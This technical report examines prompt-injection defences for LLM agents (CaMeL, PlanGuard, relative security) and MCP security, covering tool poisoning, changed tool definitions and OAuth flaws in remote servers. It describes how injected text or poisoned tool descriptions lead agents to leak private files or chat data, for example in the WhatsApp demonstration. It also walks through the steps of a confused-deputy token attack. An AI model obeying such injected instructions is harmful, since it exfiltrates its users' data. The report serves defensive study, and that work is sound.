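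If the user instead asks the agent to pay Joe back for a bouquet from a certain shop, the agent may look up the price on the web, where a hostile page can inflate it. CaMeL labels the amount with its source, but no rule checks that label, so the payment goes through.

### What an injection adds to what the agent already reveals

Data confinement requires explicit authorisation for each release of data. For an assistant that answers strangers, it can be hard to list in advance everything it is allowed to tell them. Noninterference is a simpler rule, under which nothing an attacker receives may depend on the user's data, but it would forbid the assistant from answering a meeting request with the times its user is free.

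*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, November 2026) uses the agent's normal behaviour as the standard for security. It compares the real agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and runtime monitor (the program that allows or denies each call), but whose model never obeys instructions in untrusted content. The real agent is relatively secure if, whenever an attacker can use an injection to tell apart two versions of the user's data, the attacker could also tell them apart by sending something to the reference agent.

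The formal version starts by defining a leak between two runs:

$$leak(r_1, r_2, s_1, s_2) \iff Sec(r_1)=s_1 \,\wedge\, Sec(r_2)=s_2 \,\wedge\, Act(r_1)=Act(r_2) \,\wedge\, Obs(r_1)\neq Obs(r_2)$$

Here $Sec$ is the secret data a run reads, $Act$ is what the attacker sends and $Obs$ is what the attacker sees. If the attacker sends the same thing in both runs and sees something different, the difference must come from the secrets. Relative security then requires

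$$\forall r_1, r_2 \in Runs_{real}:\quad leak(r_1, r_2, s_1, s_2) \;\Longrightarrow\; \exists v_1, v_2 \in Runs_{ref}:\ leak(v_1, v_2, s_1, s_2)$$

where each reference run starts with the same memory and trusted inputs as the real run it matches. The attacker's messages may differ between the real runs and the reference runs.

That last freedom matters in Dongol's example of an assistant that may send its user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker writes "send your calendar" without asking for a meeting, and the assistant obeys. The agent still meets the definition, because a genuine meeting request would have revealed the same calendar. Now suppose the assistant also holds a password-reset code, and an injection gets it to include the code. The agent then fails the definition, because no email would make the reference agent reveal the code.

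The definition considers which secrets an attacker can tell apart, but not how much the attacker learns at once. Suppose the reference agent lets a stranger guess a secret and answers only yes or no. The stranger can tell any two secrets apart by guessing one of them, so the definition still counts an agent as secure if an injection makes it reveal the whole secret in one message. Dongol gives a stricter version that rejects this case.

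Removing a tool can also make a secure agent insecure. If the plan includes sending the attacker a report, an injection that leaks the same report through a web request gives the attacker nothing new. Once the monitor removes the sending tool, the reference agent no longer reveals the report, so the web request becomes a new leak.

The main theorem is about a fence, where the monitor responds to the first read of untrusted content by permanently withdrawing every tool that an injection could call. With the fence, every plan is relatively secure against an attacker who sees the content and order of the agent's messages but not their timing. The theorem covers runs that end. It assumes that each injection causes a single call, and that the points at which the model obeys an injection don't depend on the secrets or the monitor's answers. Claude Code helped generate the proofs, and the proof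 checker Isabelle/HOL verified them.

The fence has to come early. Suppose the agent reads a hostile email, then withdraws the sending tool, and only then opens a secret file. The file is safe, but before the withdrawal an injection can send out whatever the agent already held in memory. A fence also stops the agent from replying after it reads. This loss doesn't count against the agent under the definition of relative security, because the reference agent runs under the same fence. Even a monitor that refuses every call meets the definition, though it is useless, so a developer has to test separately whether the agent still does its job.

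Dongol also analyses 25 small example agents, some of which model the dual LLM design. Without labels, the design leaks because the reader can copy the user's private notes into an answer that the plan then sends. With labels like CaMeL's, the monitor keeps the example secure whatever the reader does, as long as the attacker can't see refused requests. But it does so by refusing the legitimate reply too.

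In another example, the plan sends a stranger either a 1 or a 0, depending on the reader's answer. Both numbers are public constants, so each call passes the label check. An injection can make the answer depend on the private notes, and the stranger can then learn something about them from the number. The example models CaMeL's normal mode. CaMeL's strict mode also labels values with the conditions that led to them, which should close this gap, but Dongol leaves analyzing that mode to future work.

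All of this applies only to plan-then-execute agents. If the model chooses each call as it goes, there is no fixed plan, so there is no reference agent to compare it with. Dongol also excludes systems of several agents, malicious tool descriptions, injections that do damage without leaking anything, and tools whose replies depend on the query, such as a search engine that the attacker runs. The proof doesn't cover the bug-fixing pipeline, both because the pipeline has several roles and because its planner chooses the next step from their reports.

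### A plan used as a checklist

*PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) lets an ordinary agent choose its own calls but checks each one against a plan. A separate planner, which receives only the user's request and the tool definitions, lists the calls that the request should need. PlanGuard allows a call that exactly matches one on the list and blocks a call to any tool that isn't listed. If the tool is listed but the arguments differ, another model decides whether the difference is harmless.

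Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 cases of indirect prompt injection. They told the agent to obey any command it found in a tool's output, so that the model's own resistance to injection wouldn't hide weaknesses in the defence. Attacks succeeded in 72.8% of cases without PlanGuard and in none with it, and PlanGuard wrongly blocked 1.49% of legitimate actions. The list alone also stopped all the attacks, but it wrongly blocked 27% of legitimate actions in one half of the benchmark and 38% in the other. Adding the model that judges the arguments reduces these errors enough to make the system usable.

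They say it is "mathematically impossible" for hostile content to influence the planner's list. This is correct for the data that the agent retrieves, because that data never reaches the planner. But the tool definitions do reach it, and in a pipeline built on MCP, other people may write them.

Even with a clean list, a call that passes the check may be unsafe. The model that judges the arguments receives them along with the agent's stated reasons, and the agent wrote both after reading the attacker's text. Gong and Deng argue that a working injection would be hard to fit into a structured field such as a date. They don't test this, and their argument doesn't cover the agent's reasons, which are free text.

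The perfect score probably provides little evidence about this weakness. InjecAgent has 17 tools for the user's tasks and 62 for the attacker's, so checking the tool's name should be enough to stop the attack in most cases. Gong and Deng acknowledge that if the user says "Pay the bill in the email", the isolated planner can confirm that a payment is expected but cannot determine the right amount or recipient.

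### Plans that have to change

Xiang and colleagues object to fixed plans on different grounds, arguing that an agent has to revise its plan to be useful in realistic conditions. In one of their examples, an agent tries to fetch last week's sales from a billing service, but the address in its plan no longer works because the service has moved to a new version. An agent that can't change its plan will repeat the failed call. Debugging with a fixed plan is even harder, because the next step depends on the latest test log, and each patch changes the next log.

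A planner could write branches in advance for errors it expects, but Xiang and colleagues argue that it can't anticipate every error, and that an attacker who controls the signal at a branch can choose which way the program goes. Policies can't anticipate everything either. For example, a developer who asks an agent to find out why a service crashes can't say beforehand which log files the agent will need to read.

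According to Xiang and colleagues, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or policy. A design with a fixed plan can therefore do well on the benchmark and still be unable to fix a bug.

The tasks least suited to fixed plans also seem to be the most vulnerable to attack. Ma and colleagues sorted user requests by how much they leave open. In the first group, the user specifies the action and all its details. In the second, the user specifies the action but leaves the details to a document. In the third, the user tells the agent to do whatever the document says, so no planner can write a complete plan before the agent opens it. Attacks succeeded far more often in the third group.

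Xiang and colleagues propose letting outside feedback change the plan only after a check. Software applies simple rules where those are enough. When a decision depends on context, a model judges the proposed change from a structured record, without seeing the web page or email behind it. If the user's intention is unclear, the agent asks the user. They concede that this gives no complete guarantee, and aim to make easy attacks fail and harder ones require more effort. Their position paper doesn't measure how well the proposal works.

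A harmful change can still look as sensible in a structured record as the stranger's setup script did in the worker's report. Xiang and colleagues describe a similar bug report and say such cases may need a person's judgement or a company rule.

The case against completely fixed plans is convincing for debugging, but the planner still doesn't have to read the stranger's words. A developer could split the bug fix into stages, each with its own fixed plan. In the first stage, a reader model without tools reads the issue and returns only a file name and line number. Ordinary code checks that the file exists in the public project, and the planner then writes the plan for the second stage. The stranger can still send the agent to the wrong file in the public project, but can't send it to a private one or add a setup script to the plan. The pipeline would fail on bugs that need more explanation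 than a file name and line number, so the maintainer would have to handle those.

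## How MCP connects tools, and why tool descriptions are a risk

A planner that never reads the stranger's issue still reads the definitions of its tools, which come from whoever runs each MCP server. A server can therefore influence the model before the model calls any of that server's tools.

### One tool call from start to finish

In the bug-fixing pipeline, the host creates a separate client for each server. When the worker reads the stranger's issue, the parts work together as follows:

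1. The host starts the repository server as a program on the maintainer's machine, or contacts it over the network.
2. The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns a definition of each tool.
3. The host puts the tools' names, descriptions and input schemas into the model's context.
4. The model asks for the tool that reads issues and gives the issue's number as an argument.
5. The client sends a `tools/call` request, and the server fetches the issue with its own access token.
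6. The server returns the text of the issue, and the host adds it to the model's context.

The model and the server never communicate directly. The server receives only the arguments of each call, which include text from the conversation only if the model copies it there. Only the host has access to both the conversation and the traffic with every server, and the Model Context Protocol makes the host responsible for enforcing security policy and handling user consent.

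According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a tool definition can also include a display title, icons, a schema for the tool's output and annotations that describe its behaviour. The output schema would help an isolated planner like CaMeL's, which needs the structure of a result in advance, but servers don't have to provide one. If a server does, the client can check results against it, though a text field in a valid result can still contain an instruction.

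A tool result can contain text, images, audio, structured data or links to further files. If a call fails, the specification recommends that the client pass the error message to the model, so that the model can correct its request, for example by fixing the format of a date, and try again. This also gives a malicious server a standard way to send false error messages like those that redirected the agents in the tests by Triedman and colleagues.

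### Local and remote servers

MCP messages follow JSON-RPC, a convention for calling functions in another program by exchanging structured text. They mean the same thing on both of the protocol's standard transports, stdio and Streamable HTTP.

| | stdio | Streamable HTTP |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the server | The client, as a subprocess | The server's operator |
| How messages travel | One per line, through the program's standard input and output | Each client message as an HTTP POST to a single address |
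| Where credentials come from | The environment in which the server runs | The protocol's authorization framework or a custom scheme |
| Who can reach the server | The client that started it | Any program that can reach the address |
| How a client cancels a call | It sends a cancellation message | It closes the response stream |

A server that uses HTTP can also run on the user's own machine, where a malicious website may be able to reach it through DNS rebinding. In this attack, the attacker points the website's domain name to the local machine, so the browser lets the site's scripts contact the server. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires servers to check the Origin header, which identifies the site that a browser request came from. It also recommends that a local server accept connections only from its own machine.

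Stdio avoids this exposure, but the server then runs on the user's machine, often with all of the user's privileges unless a sandbox restricts it. A remote server can't open local files by itself, but its operator can change its code and tool definitions at any time. A user can keep a local server at a fixed version.

### What the July 2026 revision changed

Under the previous revision, from November 2025, a client opened an HTTP connection with an `initialize` request that stated its protocol version and capabilities. The server could answer with a session identifier, which the client then had to include in every later request. The revision of 28 July 2026 removed both steps. A request to read issue 214 now looks like this, with any login credential left out:

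```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: read_issue

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "read_issue",
    "arguments": { "number": 214 },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
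        "name": "bug-fixer", "version": "1.0"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires every request's `_meta` block to include the protocol version and the client's capabilities, which the handshake used to establish. A server must reject a request that lacks either. The sample request in the project's announcement omits both from the body, so a developer who copies it will get an error from a server that follows the final specification.

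A client can get a server's capabilities in advance by calling a new method, `server/discover`, which every server must support. If a server must keep state between calls, such as an open browser window, it returns an identifier that the model passes back as an ordinary argument. Any copy of a server can now answer any request, so an operator can run many copies without tying each client to one of them.

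A request's headers repeat the method and tool name from its body, so that a program between the client and the server can route or block the call without reading the body. A dangerous call could get past such a program if the header named a harmless tool instead of the one in the body, so a server that reads the body must reject any request in which the two disagree. A program that filters calls by their headers depends on the server to make this check.

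The revision also changed how a server requests more information during a call. Previously, it could send a request to the client over an open stream. Now it returns a result marked `input_required`, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. Model Context Protocol (2026) explained when it published the release candidate in May that a server can request information only while it is handling a client's request, so users no longer see prompts unconnected to one. A malicious server can still request information it shouldn't have, and the host should show the user which server is asking.

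A client can no longer resume a response stream that breaks. Model Context Protocol (2026) requires it to send the call again as a new request, which can make a tool write the same data twice. For example, if the repository server had already posted a comment when the connection failed, the new request could post it again unless the server recognises the repetition.

Older and newer versions of MCP will coexist for some time. On release day, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) said that support in Claude was still rolling out and that Claude's directory listed more than 950 servers.

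### What the protocol leaves to implementers

The specification defines the message format, how clients discover tools, the rules for each transport and the meaning of error codes. It also requires servers to validate their inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise their outputs. Like most of the specification's security requirements, these concern behaviour that a client can't verify from the messages, and a malicious server has no reason to comply.

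The project acknowledged this limit in the first version of the specification, published in November 2024: "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" (Model Context Protocol, 2024). The Model Context Protocol draft of the new revision contains the same sentence.

An application can run every tool call without asking the user and still conform to MCP. One of the draft's principles is that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but the same page makes "must" binding only when it is capitalised, and here it is in lower case. The final specification's page on tools says that a person SHOULD always be able to refuse a call, and the capitalised SHOULD marks a recommendation.

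Before the July revision, the NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, concluded that the specification "falls short on key security and privacy protections". The project has a reasonable defence on consent, because a message can't show that a person read and understood a dialog. Its defence is less convincing on the integrity of tool definitions, because a message format can include a version number and a signature, but the specification lists neither among the fields of a tool definition.

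### Instructions in a tool description

Tool poisoning means placing instructions to the model in a tool's name, description or schema. It is hard to rule out because legitimate descriptions also tell the model when to use the tool, what to put in each field and what to do with the result. For example, the specification advises servers that create temporary objects to state in the description when those objects expire, so that the model can take this into account.

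Suppose the search server's description says that, for better results, each query must include the contents of the project's configuration file. The model may follow this instruction and send the file to the server as part of a search. The host treats this as an ordinary call with a valid text argument. The stranger needs no bug report for this attack, and the search results can be clean, so defences that inspect only tool results will miss it.

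The search tool's description may cause harm even if the tool never runs. The host loads the descriptions of all available tools, so the text can affect a task that has nothing to do with searching. A worker that can't call the search tool is also exposed if the host still includes the description in its context. A developer should therefore remove a forbidden tool's definition from the worker's context as well as block calls to it.

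A host can show tool descriptions to the user for approval, but the user may see only a short title while the model receives the full text. An attacker can also hide instructions in the schema, in a parameter's name or description. A reviewer therefore has to see everything that the host will put in the context window.

CoSAI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), guidance from an industry coalition, lists the failure to separate input from instructions as a threat. The two are especially hard to separate in a tool description, because a model that ignored every instruction in it wouldn't know how to use the tool. With a web page, developers can ask a model to ignore every instruction and still get a useful summary.

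The Model Context Protocol draft treats descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The final text requires this for annotations, which can mark a tool as read-only, for example. If a host skips the approval prompt for every tool marked read-only, a malicious server can avoid the prompt by giving that label to a tool that deletes files. The maintainer or an administrator should decide which tools need approval, based on what each tool can actually do.

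Part of a definition can also control the client software directly. A server can mark a parameter so that the client copies its value into an HTTP header, where programs between the client and the server can read it. The specification advises server developers against marking passwords or personal data, but clients that use HTTP must follow any mark in a valid format. A careless definition could therefore put a secret into an intermediary's logs even if the model makes no mistake.

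### When several servers share a context

The worker's context contains the definitions from both the repository server and the search server, so a sentence in the search server's description can refer to the repository server's tools. The description might include an instruction that every comment on a public issue has to quote a certain private file as evidence. The worker would then read the file and post the comment through the repository server, using the maintainer's token.

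This would be hard to explain from either server's own records. The repository server would receive two valid calls, while the search server might receive none. Every definition could still match the version the maintainer approved, so tool integrity would hold. Because the influence came from a description, context isolation might also appear to hold if software checked only the data that servers return from calls.

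In a post on tool annotations, Model Context Protocol (2026) argued that risk is a property of the whole session, since users routinely combine tools from several servers. The post discussed a reader's proposal to label each tool by whether it reads private data, is exposed to untrusted content or can send data out, so that software could prevent a single run from combining all three. The bug-fixing pipeline combines them, since it can read private repositories, reads a stranger's issue and posts public comments. Under this rule, it would have to give up one of the three or ask the maintainer first.

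Such a rule could stop the leak even if the model followed the poisoned description. But it depends on correct labels, and the operator of a malicious server would have good reason to supply false ones. The rule would also interrupt many legitimate runs, because reading a public report and then private code is a normal way to fix a bug.

Servers can also interfere with each other by accident. A tool's name needs to be unique only within its own server, so two servers can both offer a tool called "search". MCP recommends that hosts tell such tools apart, such as by adding a server identifier to each name. If a host doesn't, it may send a query about private code to a public search service. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, treat attacks and the model's own errors together, because under MCP either can lead to an unauthorised action.

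The identifier should come from the host's configuration, because the protocol doesn't verify the names that servers report, and two servers can report the same one. A prefix that the user chose ensures that a call goes to the server named in it. The model can still pick the wrong tool, because a malicious server can describe its own search tool as the preferred one for all questions about code.

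### When a definition changes after approval

A server can offer a harmless tool definition when the user approves it and a poisoned one later, which is often called a rug pull. MCP can't simply forbid changes, because honest developers also add parameters, fix errors and improve descriptions. The July revision forbids servers from varying their tool lists between connections or as a side effect of other requests. A list may still change over time and differ between callers with different permissions.

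A client has two ways to learn that a server's tool list has changed. It can subscribe to notifications, in which case the server should send a message when the list changes. That message doesn't identify the tool that changed, and a malicious server can withhold it. The client can also fetch the list again when its copy expires, which happens after five minutes in the specification's example. Neither method requires the host to ask the user for approval again.

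In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs showed how an attacker can combine a changed tool definition with a shared context. Its researchers connected an agent to a genuine open-source server that could read and send the user's WhatsApp messages, and to a second server that posed as a source of random facts. The second server's tool had a harmless description when the user first approved it. When the server later restarted, it supplied a new description with instructions about sending WhatsApp messages. The agent followed them and sent data from the user's chats to the attacker's number.

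The genuine WhatsApp server carried out the agent's requests with access the user had granted, and the attackers didn't have to break WhatsApp's encryption. The application showed the user the outgoing message to confirm, but the stolen text was far to the right in the window, so a user who didn't scroll would have seen nothing unusual.

The researchers also demonstrated the attack without a malicious server. The attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message containing the instructions, and the agent read it while listing the user's chats. This is ordinary indirect prompt injection, and no check on tool definitions would have stopped it. The researchers ran both demonstrations on a system they had set up, so the results show that the attacks are possible but not how often they would succeed. Current models may be more likely to refuse, but a host that reloads descriptions without comparing them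 with the earlier versions still gives the attacker the same opportunity.

### Pinned and signed definitions

A host can pin a tool's definition with the hash check that enforces tool integrity. If the definition has changed, the host can disable the tool until the user has reviewed the new text. In the first WhatsApp demonstration, this would have shown the user the new description before the model read it. The host has to check the hash before it loads the new list into the context. Checking only when the model calls the changed tool would have been too late, because the agent in that attack did its damage by calling a different server's tool.

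The hash should cover everything that can affect the model, the user or the client. A host should include the output schema, the annotations and the display title, if it uses them, along with the three fields in Acharya and Gupta's formula. It should put the fields in a standard order before hashing, so that a harmless rearrangement doesn't look like a change.

Even a hash of the complete definition can miss text stored elsewhere. A schema may refer to a web address, and whoever controls that address can change the text there without altering the definition. The specification bars clients from fetching such references automatically, although a developer can offer an option that allows it. A host that uses this option should save the fetched text and include it in the hash.

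The client also needs to compare definitions when it recovers from an error. If a server rejects a call because a header is missing or wrong, the specification recommends that the client fetch the tool list again and repeat the call with corrected headers. A client that repeats the call automatically, without first comparing the new list with the pinned one, may accept a changed definition in the middle of a task.

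A signature adds evidence about who wrote the definition. In the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), a 2025 proposal that Gaire and colleagues list among the defences, providers sign versioned definitions. The client checks the signature with the provider's public key, and a changed definition requires a new version and new user approval. This helps when another server impersonates a known provider, or when a program between the client and the server alters the text. Such alteration is a realistic danger because the July revision lets servers mark a tool list as suitable for shared caches, which may pass the same copy to many users.

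Like the hash check, a signature doesn't show that the first version was safe, because a dishonest provider can sign a poisoned description. A server can also keep the same definition but start putting instructions in its results.

For a local server, a user can pin the software package as well as the definition, which keeps the installed code the same. This doesn't work for a remote server, because its operator can replace the code without the client seeing any difference. In both cases, someone still has to review the first version and each update. To make frequent updates easier to review, a host should show which words are new.

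### The dispute over stdio commands

To start a local server, the host reads a command from a configuration file and runs it. In April 2026, the company OX Security reported that the official MCP development kits, code libraries for building clients and servers, pass this command to the operating system without checking what it does. If the command doesn't start an MCP server, the application receives an error, but the command has already run. OX calls this a design flaw, because every application built on the kits inherits it.

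Anthropic calls the behaviour expected. It says that running a local command requires the user's permission, and that developers are responsible for checking any input that can end up in the configuration.

Anthropic's argument works for a person who adds a server on their own computer and can see the command, because stdio is meant to start programs and the person could run the same command in a terminal. The argument works less well when the person who supplies the configuration doesn't own the machine. For example, a company's web application might let customers add their own MCP servers. If the application accepts stdio configurations, a customer can run commands on the company's computer, and asking that customer for permission doesn't protect the company.

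OX's argument is strongest in that second case. A library could refuse stdio commands unless the developer enabled them, which would protect developers who hadn't thought about the danger. Checking the commands is harder because many local servers start through a tool that downloads a package and runs it, so a rule that permits the tool also permits any package it can download. A web application is safer if it lets outsiders choose only from servers that the operator has already configured.

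The MCP project also treats local commands as dangerous, but makes the client responsible for guarding against them. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server*, a proposal to change the specification, warned that applications with one-click installation could run commands the user had never reviewed. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* now requires such applications to show the whole command, label it as potentially dangerous and wait for approval, and recommends running the server in a sandbox. These rules address hidden commands, but a user who sees a package's name in the command still doesn't know what the package's code will do.

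An agent can also change the configuration without a person choosing the command. If the bug-fixing worker can write to the folder that holds the host's MCP settings, an instruction in the stranger's issue could lead it to add a server. The host might then run that server's startup command outside the container that confines the project's tests. The maintainer can prevent this by keeping the settings where the worker can't write and by configuring the host to ask for approval whenever a startup command changes.

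## Authentication and authorization in MCP

A remote MCP server, unlike one that runs over stdio, may be accessible to strangers, so it needs a way to check who is calling and what the caller may do.

Authentication establishes who someone is, and authorization determines what they may do. Neither establishes whether the user wants a particular call. If the maintainer logs in to a remote repository server and allows the agent to post comments, the server can check whose account the agent is using and whether it may comment, but not whether the maintainer wants a particular comment posted.

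### Getting access to a remote server

MCP uses OAuth 2.1, a draft standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. An authorization server logs the user in and issues an access token, a string that the client attaches to its requests to prove it has permission. The company that runs an MCP server can run its own authorization server or use another company's.

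If the bug-fixing pipeline used a remote repository server, its client would connect as follows under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026):

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it with HTTP status 401 and gives the address of a document about itself.
2. The client reads there which authorization server to use, and then fetches that server's own description to find its login and token addresses.
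3. The client presents an identifier, called a client ID, that tells the authorization server which application is asking.
4. The client generates a random secret and opens the authorization server's login page in the maintainer's browser. The request contains a hash of the secret, the repository server's address and the permissions the client wants, which OAuth calls scopes.
5. The maintainer logs in and agrees to the request.
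6. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with an authorization code.
7. The client exchanges the code and the original secret for an access token.
8. The client repeats its first request with the token attached, and attaches it to every later request too. Before answering, the repository server checks that the authorization server issued the token for it and not for some other server.

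The client never sees the maintainer's password. The random secret is part of PKCE, a technique that protects the code on its way through the browser. Someone who intercepts the code has at most the hash of the secret, so they can't exchange the code for a token. A client must stop if the authorization server doesn't advertise support for PKCE.

The first token might only allow the agent to read issues. If the worker then tries to post a comment, the server should refuse with status 403 and name the missing scope, and the client can send the maintainer through the consent page again. The new request must also include the old scopes so that the client doesn't lose access it still needs. The agent's permissions can therefore grow over a long task, and the procedure has no step for giving them back.

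### From no framework to the July 2026 revision

At launch, the core MCP specification did not cover authentication or authorization, and clients and servers could agree on their own scheme. The March 2025 revision introduced the first framework (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2025), and each later revision changed it.

| Revision | Main changes to authorization |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | None in the core specification |
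| March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1 |
| June 2025 | Servers point clients to their authorization server, clients name the server a token is for, and servers check this |
| November 2025 | A web address becomes the preferred form of client ID, and clients can request further scopes as they need them |
| July 2026 | Clients check which authorization server sent a response, and keep the credentials from each one separate |

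Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that the latest changes rely only on authorization concepts that ordinary OAuth deployments have used for years. MCP needs them written down because one client may deal with many servers and many authorization servers that have no prior relationship.

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the speed of these changes helps explain why so many servers fall short of the rules. Many developers seem to have built just enough of the login procedure for clients to connect, and left out the checks. Authorization is still optional in the July revision, so a server can omit the whole procedure, offer its tools to anyone who finds it, and still conform to the protocol.

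### What each check prevents

A token's audience is the server it is meant for. Suppose the repository server and the search server rely on the same authorization server, and neither checks the audience. Each search then gives the search server's operator a token that also works on the repository server. An audience check on the repository server prevents this by rejecting any token meant for the search server.

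The check depends on the authorization server. Clients must always name the target server in their requests, but according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), this binds the token to that server only if the authorization server supports the feature. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) calls audience confusion the most common exploit in production but gives no figures.

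When a client registers, the authorization server stores a redirect URI under its client ID. This is the address where the server sends the browser with the authorization code after login. The server must reject any request whose redirect URI does not exactly match the stored one. Otherwise an attacker could substitute their own address and collect the code.

Developers usually register an ordinary web application in advance with each service it uses. That is impractical in MCP, where any client may connect to any server. Under the March 2025 MCP rules, if a server didn't support automatic registration, a client could either ship with a built-in ID for that server or ask the user to register an application and enter its details.

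Dynamic client registration avoids this. An unknown client submits its details, including its redirect URI, and immediately receives an ID. Attackers can also register a client whose redirect URI is their own website. The July revision deprecates dynamic registration, but according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), it remains available for older authorization servers, and deprecated features must be kept for at least twelve months before removal.

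The preferred replacement came from *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents* (Carleton and Parecki, 2025). The client ID is a web address where the application's developer publishes a document listing the permitted redirect URIs. An attacker can copy a well-known application's ID but can't add a redirect URI to its document. The attacker can publish a document on another domain, but the authorization server can check that domain against its own rules. The underlying standard, *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026), was still a draft in July.

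This identifies an application but not the running copy. Desktop applications usually receive the code at an address on the user's machine, and another program on that machine can pose as the application and use the same kind of address. The authorization server must therefore show the user where the browser will go next, and should add a warning if the address is local.

Checking the issuer prevents a mix-up between two authorization servers. Suppose the maintainer connects to a malicious MCP server that specifies an authorization server run by the attacker. The attacker's authorization server redirects the browser to the legitimate one that the repository server uses. The maintainer logs in there, and the legitimate server sends a code back to the client. The client still has the attacker's authorization server recorded for this login, so it sends the code there, along with the PKCE secret.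 PKCE therefore doesn't prevent the attack.

If the response names the authorization server that issued it, the client can compare that name with the one it recorded at the start and reject the code if the two differ. In their release announcement, the maintainers gave this as a reason for the change and noted that mix-ups are more of a problem when one client uses many servers.

Clients must now compare the name whenever it is present, but including it is only recommended for authorization servers. If a server neither sends the name nor advertises that it does, the client proceeds without the check. The project expects a later revision to require authorization servers to include the name.

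The login procedure also gives a malicious MCP server new ways to attack the client, because the client fetches addresses that the server supplies. Model Context Protocol warns that such an address may lead to a service on the client's internal network, or to the internal page where a cloud machine gets its credentials. A login address can also contain a script or a shell command, so clients must accept only web addresses and must not use a shell to open them.

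### A proxy that remembers consent for the wrong client

Some MCP servers are proxies for another company's service, such as an online calendar. The proxy has a single, fixed client ID with the calendar service, whichever MCP client is using it. This makes the proxy a possible confused deputy, and Model Context Protocol describes the attack in detail:

1. The user connects an honest client through the proxy and agrees on the calendar service's consent page.
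2. The calendar service stores a cookie in the user's browser, which records that the user has approved the proxy's client ID.
3. The attacker registers a new client with the proxy and gives an address under the attacker's control as its redirect URI.
4. The attacker sends the user a link that starts a login for the new client.
5. When the user clicks the link, the calendar service finds the cookie and skips its consent page.
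6. The proxy sends an authorization code to the attacker's address.
7. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and uses the calendar through the proxy as that user.

PKCE doesn't prevent this either, because the attacker started the login and so knows the secret. The calendar service followed its own rules, since the request came from a client ID the user had approved. Only the proxy can distinguish the legitimate client from the attacker's.

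The attack works only if the proxy uses one fixed client ID, lets clients register dynamically, and doesn't get the user's consent for each client, and if the calendar service stores consent in a cookie. The official remedy is to require the proxy to get consent for each client.

The proxy must keep a list of the clients each user has approved and check it before sending the browser to the calendar service. If a client isn't on the list, the proxy shows its own consent page with the client's name, the permissions requested and the redirect URI. An attacker can register a client under a familiar name but needs the redirect URI to receive the code, so a careful user should check that address. Other rules stop a hostile site from embedding the consent page in its own and tricking the user into clicking "approve".

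The proxy gives each login a random value and checks that the calendar service returns the same value. It must store this value only after the user has agreed on the consent page, because otherwise an attacker could craft a link that bypasses that page and still passes the check. The value should work only once and expire soon, for example after ten minutes.

### Forwarded tokens and leaked handles

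In token passthrough, an MCP server accepts a token meant for another service and forwards it to that service. If the repository server did this, the client would send it a token for the repository host, and the server would attach that token to its requests to the host. This is easy to build because the server needs no login of its own.

The MCP specification forbids a server from forwarding a client's token to a repository host. If the server did so, the host's logs could attribute its requests to someone else, which would make an incident harder to investigate. Limits that depend on which service a token was issued for would stop working, and a thief with a stolen token could use the server as a relay to extract data. The server must accept only tokens issued for it and obtain a separate token for the host.

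Even then, the repository host can't identify which of the server's callers prompted a request, so the server itself has to check the caller on each call.

State handles raise a similar problem. MCP no longer has sessions, so the model carries these identifiers between calls. Model Context Protocol presents this as an advantage because the model can combine handles and pass them from one step to the next.

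Handles also appear in the model's context, so a worker might repeat one in a report or paste it into a public comment. An attacker might guess a handle if the server numbers them in order. If the server treats the handle for an open browser window as proof of identity, anyone who has it can take over the window and any accounts open in it.

A server must never treat possession of a handle as authentication. The Model Context Protocol recommends storing each handle with the ID of the user who created it, and taking the caller's ID from the verified token on each request. A different user who copies the handle then can't use it. This check doesn't separate two agents that work for the same user, because both may present tokens with the same user ID.

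### Flaws in live remote servers

In May 2026, Zhou and colleagues published a survey of remote MCP servers on the public internet. They searched FOFA and Shodan, two engines that index internet-connected machines, and found 28,715 candidate addresses. They sent each one an MCP handshake, and 7,973 gave a valid reply. Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 of these and found one that wasn't an MCP server.

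Of the 7,973 servers, 40.55% had no authentication, 29.00% used a fixed token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth. Less private data is exposed than the first figure suggests, because most of the servers without authentication in a random sample were tests or demonstrations that didn't seem to hold anything sensitive. But one was a company's internal customer database, and anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

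The researchers tested a much smaller group for flaws in their use of OAuth. Of the 2,428 OAuth servers, they kept the 1,118 that advertised dynamic registration, because registering by hand with the others would have taken too long. They then removed:

- 387 duplicates, such as several copies of one service
- 32 that turned out to need no authentication
- 573 that they couldn't test, of which 316 had strict company access controls, 207 failed to connect or run, and 50 didn't support dynamic registration after all
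- 7 that completed the login without any action by the user

That left 119, or about 5% of the OAuth servers. Every one had at least one confirmed flaw.

| Flaw | Servers affected, out of 119 |
|---|---|
| Anyone can register a client with any redirect URI | 114 |
| Accepts logins without PKCE, or with a weak form of it | 81 |
| Doesn't show the user the redirect URI | 72 |
| Accepts a redirect URI that doesn't match the registered one | 28 |
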